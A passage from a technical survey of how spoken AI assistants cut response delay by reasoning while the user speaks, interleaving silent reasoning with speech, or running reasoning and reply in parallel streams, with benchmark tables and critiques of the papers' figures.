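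Shih and colleagues used Moshi, an open full-duplex model that processes three streams in parallel: the user's audio, its own audio and its own text. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in more of the user's speech and produces one text token. Speech needs far fewer text tokens than that, so the text stream is mostly padding. They trained Moshi to write a running transcript of the user's words in the text stream, followed by a chain of thought. Their training data came from about 690,000 written reasoning problems, which a language model rewrote as spoken questions.

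With the reasoning placed after the question, accuracy rose 2.4-fold on average across five reasoning tests. The transcript accounted for much of the gain. Without it, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 77.7 to 55.8 percent. But Moshi produces only 12.5 text tokens per second, so the 400-token chain from the running example would take 32 seconds. A version trained for GSM8K wrote an average of 119 reasoning tokens on that test, which take 9.5 seconds.

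To move the reasoning earlier, Shih and colleagues needed to know how much of each training question the model had to hear. Their measure, question completeness, compares the probability that a language model gives to the correct reasoning and answer after hearing the first p words with the probability it gives after all N words:

completeness(p) = 1 − D(X_N, X_p) / D(X_N, X_0)

Here X_p is the probability after p words, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Completeness is 0 before the question starts and 1 when it ends. In "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?", it is already high at "France", but in "What is the capital of France?" it stays low until the last word.

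Shih and colleagues then moved the reasoning in each training example to the first word at which completeness passed a threshold, such as 0.95. The trained model has learned from these examples when to begin, so it does not calculate completeness when it talks to a user. It starts reasoning by writing a special token. A lower threshold makes it start sooner, which reduces both delay and accuracy. At the same delay, this method was 4 percent more accurate on ARC-Easy than starting a fixed number of words before the end.

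Moving the reasoning earlier did not make it shorter, so Shih and colleagues added direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely. For each question, they forced the model to start reasoning early and sampled several responses. One round of training favoured correct answers, which improved accuracy on every test but slightly increased the delay. In another, the preferred response was correct and had short reasoning, while the rejected one was wrong. The table below shows the effect of this second round on a model that started reasoning at a threshold of 0.75, with their token counts converted to seconds.

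| Test | Accuracy, original Moshi | Accuracy, reasoning after the question | Accuracy, early start | Accuracy, early start and shorter reasoning | Delay, early start | Delay, early start and shorter reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 30.2% | 77.7% | 62.8% | 65.4% | 3.9 s | 1.0 s |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 21.5% | 59.8% | 43.2% | 46.0% | 4.0 s | 1.1 s |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 22.8% | 56.1% | 45.1% | 45.3% | 4.0 s | 1.0 s |
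| PIQA (everyday physics) | 23.8% | 56.9% | 40.7% | 46.0% | 3.7 s | 1.5 s |
| GSM8K (maths) | 8.7% | 16.1% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 6.1 s | 3.9 s |
| LLaMA-Questions (facts) | 42.8% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 56.9% | 2.8 s | 1.7 s |

Shih and colleagues describe the result as a 70 percent reduction in latency without loss of accuracy, but this is true only in comparison with the model that already started early, and the reduction averages about 60 percent across the six tests. The final version is 12 percentage points less accurate on ARC-Easy and 11 points less accurate on PIQA than the model that waits for the whole question. Much of the saving also comes from shorter reasoning (a smaller R) rather than a larger L, and shorter reasoning could help a model that waits too.

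Early reasoning need not reduce accuracy this much. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni to choose every half second between waiting and writing a short thought. After the user stops speaking, the model writes one last thought and answers. The training rewarded correct answers, well-timed thoughts and a brief last thought. The trained model averaged 70.3 percent accuracy on a similar set of tests. The untrained model averaged 67.6 percent in the same streaming set-up and 70.8 percent when it heard each question in full before reasoning.

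However, the delay barely fell. The last thought shrank from 10.4 to 9.0 tokens on average, which saves about 0.02 seconds at 80 tokens per second. The result shows that a model can learn to reason on partial speech with little loss, but not that it can hide the delay from a chain of several hundred tokens this way.

### Reasoning without words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Thought*, object to any written reasoning while the model is listening. They argue that text does not stay synchronized with speech, because the model cannot reason about words it has not yet heard. The user may also stop speaking at any moment, and a model partway through a written chain must then end it before replying, which adds delay and complicates the system.

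Their alternative, FLAIR, is a full-duplex model that reasons in numerical states, as the model in *AURAL* does. A conventional full-duplex model produces a silence token at every step while it listens, and then receives that token as part of its next input. FLAIR skips the choice of a token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. FLAIR averages the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities, and feeds the result into the next step:

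next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its embedding. The model adds this average to the newest piece of the user's speech 12.5 times per second, so it can carry several possible continuations forward without committing to one. A separate output predicts when to start replying, and once the reply starts, the model writes ordinary text tokens. Because the model has no chain to finish, in principle it has no reasoning left to do when the user stops speaking.

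Nobody can write out the correct numerical states for FLAIR to imitate, so Wu and colleagues trained a second network, the expert, to supply them. The expert receives the whole conversation, including the correct reply, and learns to produce states that make the reply easier to predict. The voice model learns to match those states using only the audio so far. The expert is needed only during training.

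With this reasoning switched on, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 56.2 percent on MMSU, a multiple-choice test of spoken language understanding and reasoning, and from 73 to 78 percent on LLaMA-Questions. Accuracy fell from 53.8 to 51.2 percent on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The delay before a reply rose from 0.33 to 0.39 seconds.

The objection applies only partly to SHANKS, because the system can cut off a chunk of reasoning at any point. Its text still lags behind the speech, though, and the final chunk of reasoning adds delay. The objection applies more to Shih and colleagues' model, which continues reasoning after the user stops, for one to four seconds in the final version. However, Moshi receives new speech at every step as it reasons, so its text is not cut off from what the user is saying.

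An earlier system by some of the same researchers suggests that written reasoning can stop quickly. In *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write short notes as it listened, each labelled as an entity, intent, action, piece of knowledge or logical rule. For a restaurant booking, a note might record that the meal is for a birthday. The notes are useful even if the user stops speaking before the list is complete. Writing them raised the average delay from 0.45 to 0.68 seconds. This increase of 0.23 seconds is larger than FLAIR's 0.06 but much smaller than the objection implies.

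It is unclear whether FLAIR can replace a long chain of thought. Wu and colleagues did not test it on maths. They also left SHANKS and the model by Shih and colleagues out of their comparison because code, training data or results on common tests were missing. The length of the question also fixes the number of steps FLAIR can take, so a three-second question gives it about 37, whether the question is easy or hard.

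### When the end changes the question

A traveller might ask for a flight to New York and then say "actually, make that Boston". *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* tests assistants on 100 requests recorded by 12 speakers, and about a fifth of the requests include such a correction. To pass, an assistant must call exactly the right tools with the right details. GPT-Realtime passed 58.8 percent of the requests with corrections, the best result among six systems. A cascade of OpenAI components passed only 17.6 percent of them, compared with 45 percent of all requests.

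Early reasoning cannot be the only cause, since the cascade does not run its language model until it classifies the turn as over. However, it started talking before the user had finished in 33 percent of its turns, so it may sometimes have missed the correction. Among the other five systems, those that called tools early more often tended to do worse. Grok made 41.6 percent of its first calls before the user finished and passed 29.4 percent of the corrections, while GPT-Realtime made 10.8 percent of its first calls early. With so few systems and recordings, this pattern is only suggestive.

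*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, says that corrections are harder to handle when they arrive after reasoning has begun, and that this is still an open problem. If the model notices the correction and restarts, L shrinks to the time left after the correction. In the running example, a correction in the last word brings back the full five-second delay. The assistant can discard a wrong search, but a ticket it has already booked may be hard to cancel. A late phrase can also turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

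If the model does not detect that an early conclusion is wrong, that conclusion can end up in its answer. In an example from Shih and colleagues, the user asks what a friend who has just finished college will want to do next: enrol again, get a job or pay for college. The model began reasoning before it heard "get a job", wrote that rivers flow through valleys, and gave that as its answer. After the training that favoured correct answers, the model began reasoning at the same point but used the later words and answered correctly.

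In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi to correct itself more explicitly. The model marks each step of its reasoning as right or wrong and rewrites any step it marks wrong. In one problem, a rug is five feet wider than a chair, but the user gives the chair's width only near the end. The model first wrote that the rug was five feet wide. It then marked this as wrong and added the chair's width of three feet to get eight feet.

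On GSM8K, with a threshold of 0.85, such corrections raised accuracy from 20 to 28 percent but also increased the delay from 6.1 to 9.6 seconds. After preference training to shorten the reasoning, the best version was 11 percentage points more accurate than a model that waited for the whole question and did not correct itself. The delay was nearly the same because the corrections used up the time saved by starting early.

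In 4 percent of the recordings in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the system made the right tool calls but still used wrong or outdated results in its answer. The effect of early processing also depends on the model. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) compares thirteen families of language models with and without it. Qwen3-14B improved from 55 to 73 percent when it could act on partial speech, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 22 points and Mistral-7B lost 20. The paper attributes the losses to models acting before the user had reached the point of the question. Some of the gains came from models that spoke more often in the streaming set-up, so these gains do not necessarily reflect better reasoning.

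### Discarded work and short questions

Reasoning on partial speech also produces text that the final answer may not need. For a 49-second recording like those in the tutoring test, SHANKS can generate twelve chunks of 320 tokens, or 3,840 in all, nearly ten times the 400-token chain in the running example. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this significantly increases computing costs, which the operator pays. On a shared processor, the extra work may also slow down replies to other users.

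Short questions leave little time to reason while the user is speaking. The factual questions in LLaMA-Questions last three seconds on average, but SHANKS needs a four-second chunk of speech before it can start reasoning, so on a typical question it could not start until the user stopped. Shih and colleagues' final model still had a delay of 1.7 seconds on these questions, compared with 1.0 seconds on ARC-Easy, where the questions are nearly five times as long.

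Many questions to a voice assistant are just as short. If someone asks, "Is there still time to catch the last ferry?", the request isn't clear until the final word, so the user still waits through almost all of the five seconds of reasoning that follow.

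## Alternating silent reasoning with chunks of speech

A model can reason while its reply plays, which helps when a short question leaves little time to reason while the user speaks. It can generate two seconds of speech in well under two seconds and use the remaining time for silent reasoning. In this method, called interleaving, a single model alternates between reasoning tokens and pieces of its reply. The user hears unbroken speech as long as each piece is ready before the previous one ends.

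### Spare time during playback

Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH*, worked out how much reasoning fits into this time. Their starting point was GLM-4-Voice, an open spoken language model with nine billion parameters, which alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens. The 26 speech tokens play for about two seconds. At 80 tokens per second on an A100, the model can generate 160 tokens in that time. The next chunk of text and speech needs 39 of them, which leaves

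80 × 2 − (13 + 26) = 121

tokens for reasoning. Chiang and colleagues set each reasoning chunk to 100 tokens. A decoder turns the speech tokens into sound in parallel, so that step takes nothing from the budget. The margin is thinner at the start because the first chunk of speech lasts only 1.6 seconds. At exactly 80 tokens per second, that leaves room for 89 reasoning tokens, and a full chunk of 100 would cause a gap of about 0.14 seconds.

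The budget shrinks quickly when generation slows down, as it might on an older processor or one serving several users. The table shows the effect if the model still writes 100 reasoning tokens per chunk. Its top speed is the one Chiang and colleagues give for an H100, a newer processor.

| Generation speed | Room for reasoning in 2 s | Time to generate the next chunk | Pause before it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
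| 123 tokens/s | 207 tokens | 1.1 s | None |
| 80 tokens/s | 121 tokens | 1.7 s | None |
| 40 tokens/s | 41 tokens | 3.5 s | 1.5 s |

Reducing the generation speed from 80 to 40 tokens per second cuts the number of reasoning tokens the model can generate during each chunk of speech by two thirds, because it must still generate 39 tokens for the next chunk. The user then hears two seconds of speech, 1.5 seconds of silence, two more seconds of speech, and so on until the reasoning is complete. A typical maths reply would contain two or three of these pauses.

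An operator with slower hardware can shorten the reasoning chunks without retraining the model by inserting the end-of-chunk token early. Chiang and colleagues tried lengths from 60 to 100 tokens. With 80 or more, the model kept about 90 percent of its accuracy, and with 70 or more it still did better than a model that did not reason. At 40 tokens per second, there is time for only 41 reasoning tokens per chunk, which is fewer than they tested.

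### Reasoning first or speech first

STITCH has two versions. STITCH-R begins with a chunk of reasoning, so it generates 139 tokens before the first sound, which takes 1.7 seconds at 80 tokens per second. STITCH-S begins with a chunk of speech and needs 39 tokens, or 0.5 seconds, the same as a model that does not reason. A version of the same model that finishes reasoning before it speaks generated an average of 360 reasoning tokens on GSM8K, so its first sound would take about five seconds.

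Chiang and colleagues trained each version on about 400,000 examples of dialogue, maths and factual questions. For the maths problems, they used an existing written solution as the chain of thought and had GPT-4o condense it into a short spoken answer. They then cut each chain of thought into 100-token pieces, without regard to meaning, and placed the pieces between chunks of the reply. In one of the trained model's replies, a reasoning chunk ends in the middle of the figure $80,000, and the zeros follow after two seconds' worth of speech.

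The STITCH training data excludes every example whose reasoning filled more chunks than its spoken text. In those examples, the reply would end before the reasoning did, so the last steps could not affect what the user heard. The trained model learned to finish reasoning before it finished speaking. On GSM8K, STITCH-R averaged 3.2 chunks of reasoning and 5.7 chunks of text. However, the filter discards the examples with the most reasoning relative to speech, probably including some of the hardest problems.

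### Accuracy on maths and general questions

The table compares both versions with the original GLM-4-Voice and with two models that Chiang and colleagues trained on the same questions, one without reasoning and one that thinks before speaking. The last column gives the average score on four datasets that require little reasoning. Three contain factual questions, and the fourth, AlpacaEval, contains open-ended requests, with GPT-4o scoring the responses.

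| Model | AddSub | MultiArith | SinglEq | SVAMP | GSM8K | Maths average | Other average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 59.4 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| No reasoning | 66.1 | 70.7 | 78.0 | 64.4 | 35.7 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Think-before-speaking | 79.8 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 75.3 | 64.9 | 79.1 | 58.6 |
| STITCH-R | 78.9 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 73.8 | 58.7 | 78.7 | 56.0 |
| STITCH-S | 81.7 | 87.9 | 91.7 | 72.2 | 56.7 | 78.0 | 57.0 |

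On average, STITCH-S scores 15 points higher at maths than the model without reasoning and only one point lower than the model that thinks before speaking. But the average gives the 109 problems in AddSub as much weight as the 1,310 in GSM8K. On AddSub, STITCH-S solves just two more problems than the model that thinks before speaking. On GSM8K, the hardest of the five sets, STITCH-S scores eight points lower than that model and STITCH-R six points lower. Interleaving seems to reduce accuracy more on harder problems.

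The 15-point gain also overstates the value of reasoning during the reply, since training on worked solutions helps by itself. Chiang and colleagues trained another model on examples with and without reasoning, so they could switch its reasoning on and off. It averaged 67.4 percent with reasoning off and 77.5 percent with it on, a difference of about ten points.

These scores are for the model's text output. When Chiang and colleagues scored transcripts of the audio instead, STITCH-S averaged 71.7 percent in maths, think-before-speaking 73.3 and no reasoning 58.0, so the gaps stayed about the same. A further test confirmed that the spoken words depend on the reasoning. Replacing STITCH-R's reasoning with a stronger model's improved its answers, while using reasoning from a model with one billion parameters made them worse.

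Listeners noticed the shorter wait and rated both STITCH-S and STITCH-R as more responsive than think-before-speaking. They heard pairs of replies to 100 GSM8K questions, with the opening silence included, and compared their responsiveness on a scale from −3 to +3. Against think-before-speaking, STITCH-S scored 1.69 and STITCH-R scored 1.16. Listeners rated only responsiveness, so the scores do not show which answers they preferred.

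### Switching every few tokens

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) switches between speech and reasoning far more often. The model repeatedly writes two reply tokens, then eight reasoning tokens. It has a thinker-talker design based on the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, so the thinker has to write only text. At 100 tokens per second, the thinker produces 20 reply tokens per second, more than the 12.5 that Xie and colleagues say playback requires. At 40 tokens per second, it would produce only eight, and the speech would break up.

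In the final version of Xie and colleagues' system, the surrounding program inserts markers at fixed positions to switch the model between silent reasoning and speech. When they left the switching points unmarked, the model drifted away from the alternating pattern, and when they trained it to place the markers itself, it did so unreliably.

The model does so little reasoning between one pair of reply tokens and the next that the reply can easily get ahead of the reasoning, which Xie and colleagues call anticipation drift. To prevent this, they built a training set of three million spoken maths problems. In each example, the reasoning begins with the calculation, while the reply opens with a softening phrase or some context. After they interleaved the two texts, a GPT model rejected examples in which the reply revealed something too early. The reasoning is about twice as long as the reply,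 but the model writes four reasoning tokens for every reply token, so it should finish reasoning about halfway through the reply.

On Spoken-MQA, a benchmark of spoken maths questions, Mini-Omni-Reasoner scored 68.6 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for the model it started from. It gained more in plain arithmetic (from 64.9 to 77.3 percent) than in word problems (from 64.0 to 68.1 percent). The paper's abstract reports these gains as relative increases of 19.1 and 6.4 percent. Replies averaged 43 words, compared with 116 for a Qwen2.5-Omni model that speaks its working aloud. At 150 words per minute, that saves the listener almost half a minute.

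It is less clear how much accuracy the interleaving itself adds, because Xie and colleagues did not compare it with a think-before-speaking version of their own model. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* lists Mini-Omni-Reasoner's 60.5 percent on the multi-step problems next to 85.6 percent for a serial model, but that model is more than twice as large and had different training data. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Thinking-while-speaking*. They got 69.4 percent on Spoken-MQA, slightly more than Mini-Omni-Reasoner, just by prompting the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni to include brief reasoning in its answers. The two papers may have marked answers differently, since their scores for the starting model also differ.

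### Blocks that hold a complete thought

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Reasoner*, object to cutting the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, arguing that the resulting fragments are not usable steps and that frequent switching makes the reasoning less coherent. Their model, built on Step-Audio 2 mini, uses longer blocks of 60 reasoning tokens and 125 reply tokens. Of the reply tokens, 25 are text and 100 are audio, which plays for four seconds. At 45 tokens per second, generating all 185 tokens takes 4.1 seconds, which just fits because decoding the audio adds slightly to the time available. In general, each reasoning block must be less than half as long as the reply block.

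Li and colleagues still cut their training examples at exactly 60 and 125 tokens. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, to teach the model to end each block with a complete thought. They also reward speech that follows from the preceding reasoning, blocks that do not contradict each other, and a correct final answer in a natural voice. Without reinforcement learning, the model scored 62.5 on VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants, which is lower than the original model scored with no reasoning.

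The table shows the final results, with timings from VoiceBench. The real-time factor is the time the model takes to generate a reply divided by the time the reply takes to play.

| Model | VoiceBench | GSM8K | Time to first audio | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 67.24 | 48.35% | 6.28 s | 2.39 |
| Think-before-speaking | 73.80 | 79.21% | 20.35 s | 7.04 |
| Dual-Reasoner | 73.41 | 78.69% | 3.65 s | 1.05 |

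Dual-Reasoner is almost as accurate as the model that thinks before speaking, and its first sound comes 16.7 seconds sooner. The abstract compares its accuracy with that of the original model (73.41 versus 67.24), but compares its time to first sound with that of the think-before-speaking model (3.65 versus 20.35 seconds). Dual-Reasoner also starts 2.6 seconds sooner than the original model. Alternating reasoning with speech cannot explain that difference, because the original model writes no reasoning.

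A wait of 3.65 seconds is still more than seven times the 500 ms budget. The model starts slowly, and it generates a full block of reasoning and a block of speech before the user hears anything. In one run that Li and colleagues logged, these two blocks took four seconds. Once speech starts, it should play without gaps. With a real-time factor of 1.05, a 20-second reply takes 21 seconds to generate, and the initial wait more than covers the extra second.

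Longer blocks improve the reasoning but lengthen that wait. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy on MMAR, a test of reasoning about speech, music and other sounds, was 43.2 percent with 30 reasoning tokens per block, 47.0 percent with 60 and 50.2 percent with 90. Dual-Reasoner also follows detailed instructions less well than the original model. It scored 40.6 on that part of VoiceBench, compared with 45.4 for the original model and 34.1 for the think-before-speaking model.

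Du and colleagues split the reply rather than the reasoning. They divided each training answer at natural pauses, into pieces a person might say in one breath, and wrote a matching segment of reasoning for each piece. During reinforcement learning, a reasoning segment earned the full reward for length if it matched a target length, and none if it was 50 percent too long or too short. The model averaged 49.3 percent on four tests of maths and logic, compared with 51.1 percent for a version that thinks first and 36.9 percent for one that gives a quick explanation without silent reasoning. They classify their model as able to respond instantly but do not give its delay in seconds.

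### Easy and hard questions on the same schedule

Each schedule fixes how much the model can reason for each word it says. STITCH allows 100 reasoning tokens for 13 text tokens of the reply, a ratio of almost eight to one. The ratio is four to one in Mini-Omni-Reasoner and 2.4 to one in Dual-Reasoner, which generates many audio tokens at a lower speed. The hardware and the model's design determine these ratios, regardless of how much reasoning a question needs.

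When an easy question needs less reasoning than the schedule allows, a STITCH model can mark its reasoning as finished and use the remaining cycles for speech alone. Li and colleagues also trained on a mixture of short and long reasoning, so that everyday requests would not trigger long chains.

Hard questions are a bigger problem because the assistant has to keep talking while it reasons. The ferry question from the running example needs a 400-token chain, generated at 80 tokens per second. STITCH-S needs four reasoning chunks for this, so the fifth chunk of speech is the first that can draw on the complete chain. The user hears the first sound after half a second but does not hear the fifth chunk until about eight seconds after asking. A think-before-speaking model would stay silent for 5.5 seconds and could then open with the answer. Interleaving removes five seconds of silence here but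 delays the answer by more than two seconds.

If both models gave the same wordy reply, the interleaved one would finish about five seconds sooner. The benefit of interleaving therefore depends largely on whether the opening words are useful. For a maths tutor, restating the problem and the first steps may be part of a good answer, but someone running for a ferry wants a yes or no. With a reasoning chain of 5,000 tokens, STITCH-S would have to talk for about 100 seconds before giving its conclusion.

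*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* separates reasoning from speech so that the two don't have to follow a fixed ratio, but it presents this as a trade-off, not as always better. Some systems with parallel streams can also pause the speech when the reasoning falls behind.

### Early commitment to an answer

*SayWhen* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls speaking early an "irreversible public commitment", since an assistant cannot take back a word the user has heard. STITCH-S produces its first 13 text tokens before any reasoning, and they usually just restate the question. Asked how many dozens of eggs Claire will eat in four weeks, the model began "Claire makes a 3-egg omelette every morning", which no later calculation could contradict. Chiang and colleagues think such openings are why STITCH-S is nearly as accurate as STITCH-R. Shorter answers leave less room for them. On TriviaQA,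 a set of factual questions, STITCH-S's replies averaged 28 text tokens, so nearly half of a typical reply came before any reasoning.

Later parts of a reply can also get ahead of the reasoning. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4o check STITCH's 1,310 replies to GSM8K, and it found that about 5 percent gave a calculated result that the reasoning had not yet reached. One reply gave 120 as 40 percent of a city's fireworks when the reasoning had worked out only the total, 300. The reasoning reached 120 two chunks later. Chiang and colleagues do not report how many of the other early results were wrong.

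None of the papers on interleaving reports how often replies contradict themselves, but Du and colleagues' fluency scores set an upper limit for their model. Another language model gave each reply 0 if its parts contradicted each other, 1 if it was correct but disjointed, and 2 if it was coherent. The final version averaged 1.83 on maths problems, 0.17 below the maximum. A contradictory reply loses two points, so at most 8.5 percent of the replies can have scored 0. For an earlier version, which averaged 1.65, the limit is 17.5 percent. The real rates may be much lower, because disjointed replies also lower the average.

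Preventing contradictions matters for accuracy. Dual-Reasoner's VoiceBench score fell from 73.4 to 65.3 when Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency between distant blocks. Removing the reward for complete blocks, or the reward for speech that follows from the reasoning, had a smaller effect.

If the reasoning exposes a mistake in what the assistant has already said, the assistant has to correct itself aloud. Interleaved training data may give models little practice at this. In STITCH's maths examples, GPT-4o wrote each spoken answer from a finished solution, so the answers didn't need false starts or corrections. Chiang and colleagues also tried a version of STITCH-R whose reasoning had no access to the words already spoken, and its maths accuracy was similar to the ordinary version's. The ordinary version may therefore make little use of its own speech to catch mistakes.

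Revision rates for RetroThinker, a model that marks and rewrites its own reasoning steps, suggest roughly how often a voice assistant might need to correct itself, although RetroThinker corrects only hidden reasoning. After preference training, it revised at least one step in 7.2 percent of GSM8K problems when it started reasoning near the end of the question (a completeness threshold of 0.95), and in 30.5 percent when it started earlier (a threshold of 0.85). Shih and colleagues classified the revisions made by a version that started even earlier and found that 42 percent left the logic unchanged, so an assistant that announced every revision would often correct something that was already right.

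It is safer to open with words that will remain appropriate whatever the reasoning finds. Huang and colleagues apply this idea to a system that starts speaking before the user has finished. If a caller says "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether", the system predicts four possible endings and looks for a first step that they all share, such as "I'll pull up the order". In a test on 72 unfinished requests, it said nothing that conflicted with the rest of the request. A version that relied on the single most likely ending sometimes did, with an average conflict score of 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 3. But the cautious system spoke early without a conflict less often, in 6.0 percent of cases compared with 8.2 percent for the other version. In an interleaved reply, restating the question would be a safe opening, but "Sure, here's how" would not, since the reasoning might still show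 that the request is harmful.

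## Reasoning and speaking in parallel streams

An interleaved model produces reasoning and speech in a single sequence of tokens, so each delays the other. A system can avoid this by running two streams at once, one for the chain of thought and one for the reply. Each new word of the reply can then draw on all the reasoning generated so far.

A second stream adds little time. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, and when it serves a single conversation, this takes longer than the arithmetic. The processor can therefore compute a second token in the same pass with little extra time. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one token per stream in every pass. One model with four billion parameters solved logic problems in one stream and checked the solution in another. Its time per pass, calculated as its delay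 divided by the length of its longest stream, was only 3 to 13 percent longer than that of single-stream versions. It was as accurate as a version that checked its solution afterwards (about 65 percent), with 41 percent less delay. In these tests, the models reasoned while reading the question, not while speaking.

### Changing the order of tokens

Yakushev and colleagues developed AsyncReasoning, a method that lets existing reasoning models generate their reasoning and their reply in parallel streams without further training. The same model runs as both a "thinker," which writes the chain of thought, and a "writer," which writes the reply.

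Parallel generation is difficult because reasoning models are trained on text in which a request comes first, then a chain of thought, then a reply. New thoughts now keep arriving after the reply has begun, but the stream writing the reply needs to process them as if they had all come before the reply.

The solution relies on positional encoding, the way a language model keeps track of word order. To predict the next token, the model compares the newest token with every earlier one. The comparison itself ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Most current models add the order by rotating the list of numbers that represents each token, through an angle proportional to the token's position. If both hands of a clock turn by the same amount, the angle between them stays the same. In the same way, the comparison depends only on how far apart two tokens are:

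R(m)q · R(n)k = q · R(n − m)k

Here q represents the newest token, at position m; k represents an earlier token, at position n; and R is the rotation for a given position. A system can change the apparent order of the text by adjusting the angles, without moving anything in memory.

AsyncReasoning keeps the request, the thoughts and the reply in separate memory blocks, and numbers the tokens in each block from zero. When the system generates a reply token, it rotates the query vector by a different angle for each block, so that the blocks appear to follow one another. If the request has 100 tokens, the thoughts 60 and the reply 10, the newest reply token is 9 places from the start of the reply, 69 from the start of the thoughts and 169 from the start of the request. When the system adds a token to the thoughts, the last two distances become 70 and 170, but the data already in memory doesn't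 change.

In the original design, the thinker also reads the reply, which appears before its thoughts like an earlier turn. The default set-up for the later tests gives the thinker only the request and its own thoughts, so it cannot detect errors already in the reply. A version that encouraged the thinker to take the reply into account behaved erratically on some tests.

Many newer models need a further step, because some of their layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a record of each token. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, store each block as an operation on that summary:

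summary after = summary before × A + B

The system calculates the matrices A and B from the tokens in the block. It can then apply the thoughts first and the reply second, whatever order the model wrote them in. Tests of this extension covered video, games and system monitoring, but not speech.

### Deciding when to pause

The writer can run out of thoughts to express. After every 20 reasoning tokens, or sooner if the thinker finishes a paragraph, the system inserts a question: "are my current thoughts enough to write the next paragraph or formula?" It then compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next token. If "yes" is more likely, both streams continue. Otherwise, the thinker continues while the writer pauses until a later check gives "yes". The system deletes each question from memory so that it does not disturb the reasoning.

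Each check takes at least one extra pass, and together the checks add about 5 percent more work at the default frequency. More frequent checks let the writer start earlier but can lengthen the silence overall. On MATH-500, a set of 500 medium-difficulty maths problems, checking every 5 tokens instead of every 20 cut the time to the first reply token from 4.3 to 2.8 seconds but raised the total silence from 102 to 170 seconds. Checking every 50 tokens reduced the total silence to 82 seconds, but accuracy fell from 93.8 to 91.8 percent.

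The writer paused more often when Yakushev and colleagues reversed the question so that "yes" meant pause, which suggests that the model leans towards "yes" whatever the question. They also tried pausing the writer whenever more than ten seconds of finished speech were waiting to be played. This gives the thinker more time without the user hearing a pause, but it makes accuracy depend on the speed of the processor and the speech synthesiser, so they kept the yes/no question.

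### Accuracy and delay

The table shows results from two tests of Qwen3-32B and two of GPT-OSS. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-OSS models, so their baseline is low reasoning effort.

| Test and model | Mode | Accuracy | First reply token | Total silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen3-32B | Full reasoning | 53% | 1,914 s | 1,915 s |
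| | No reasoning | 20% | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| | Parallel | 49% | 5.4 s | 486 s |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | Full reasoning | 94% | 649 s | 650 s |
| | No reasoning | 84% | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| | Parallel | 94% | 4.3 s | 102 s |
| ZebraLogic, GPT-OSS-120B | Normal effort | 81% | 269 s | 269 s |
| | Low effort | 48% | 248 s | 248 s |
| | Parallel | 75% | 7.5 s | 132 s |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-20B | Normal effort | 73% | 45.3 s | 45.3 s |
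| | Low effort | 64% | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| | Parallel | 70% | 2.4 s | 6.4 s |

On the AIME problems, the parallel version kept most of the benefit of reasoning. The four-point loss could be due to chance, since each version attempted only 30 problems, ten times each. The first token came after 5.4 seconds, but pauses throughout the reply would add another eight minutes of silence. On MATH-500, a typical reply contained 102 seconds of silence and 101 seconds of speech.

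Reasoning and speaking in parallel cut GPT-OSS-20B's silence on MMLU-Pro from 45.3 to 6.4 seconds. Replies were about as long as before (224 tokens instead of 206), so longer speech doesn't explain the drop. Low effort took slightly less time but was six points less accurate. The larger GPT-OSS-120B gained less on the same test. It scored 77 percent with 13.4 seconds of silence in parallel, and 75 percent with 11.8 seconds at low effort.

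A short total delay can also be misleading, because the reply itself may take a long time to finish. On AIME, another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, cut its silence from about 30 minutes to between two and five seconds (the paper gives both figures), while its accuracy fell only from 67 to 62 percent. But its average reply grew from 573 tokens to about 13,600, which would take roughly an hour to read aloud.

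The times in seconds probably overstate the method's benefit. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B took about 173 milliseconds per pass with full reasoning but 76 in parallel, perhaps because the two versions ran on different code. At the faster speed, the full chain would have taken about 286 seconds, and parallel streams would have cut the silence by a factor of just under three instead of more than six. Some of the remaining saving comes from shorter reasoning, because the parallel version needed 39 percent fewer passes in total. The total silence for Qwen3-32B on ZebraLogic is also inconsistent, at 16 seconds in one of the paper's tables and 139 in another.

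Parallel reasoning can slow down answers to easy questions with little gain in accuracy. On spoken maths problems, Qwen3-32B scored 83 percent without reasoning and 84 percent with parallel reasoning, while its silence rose from 2.3 to 15.5 seconds.

### Small models that answer too early

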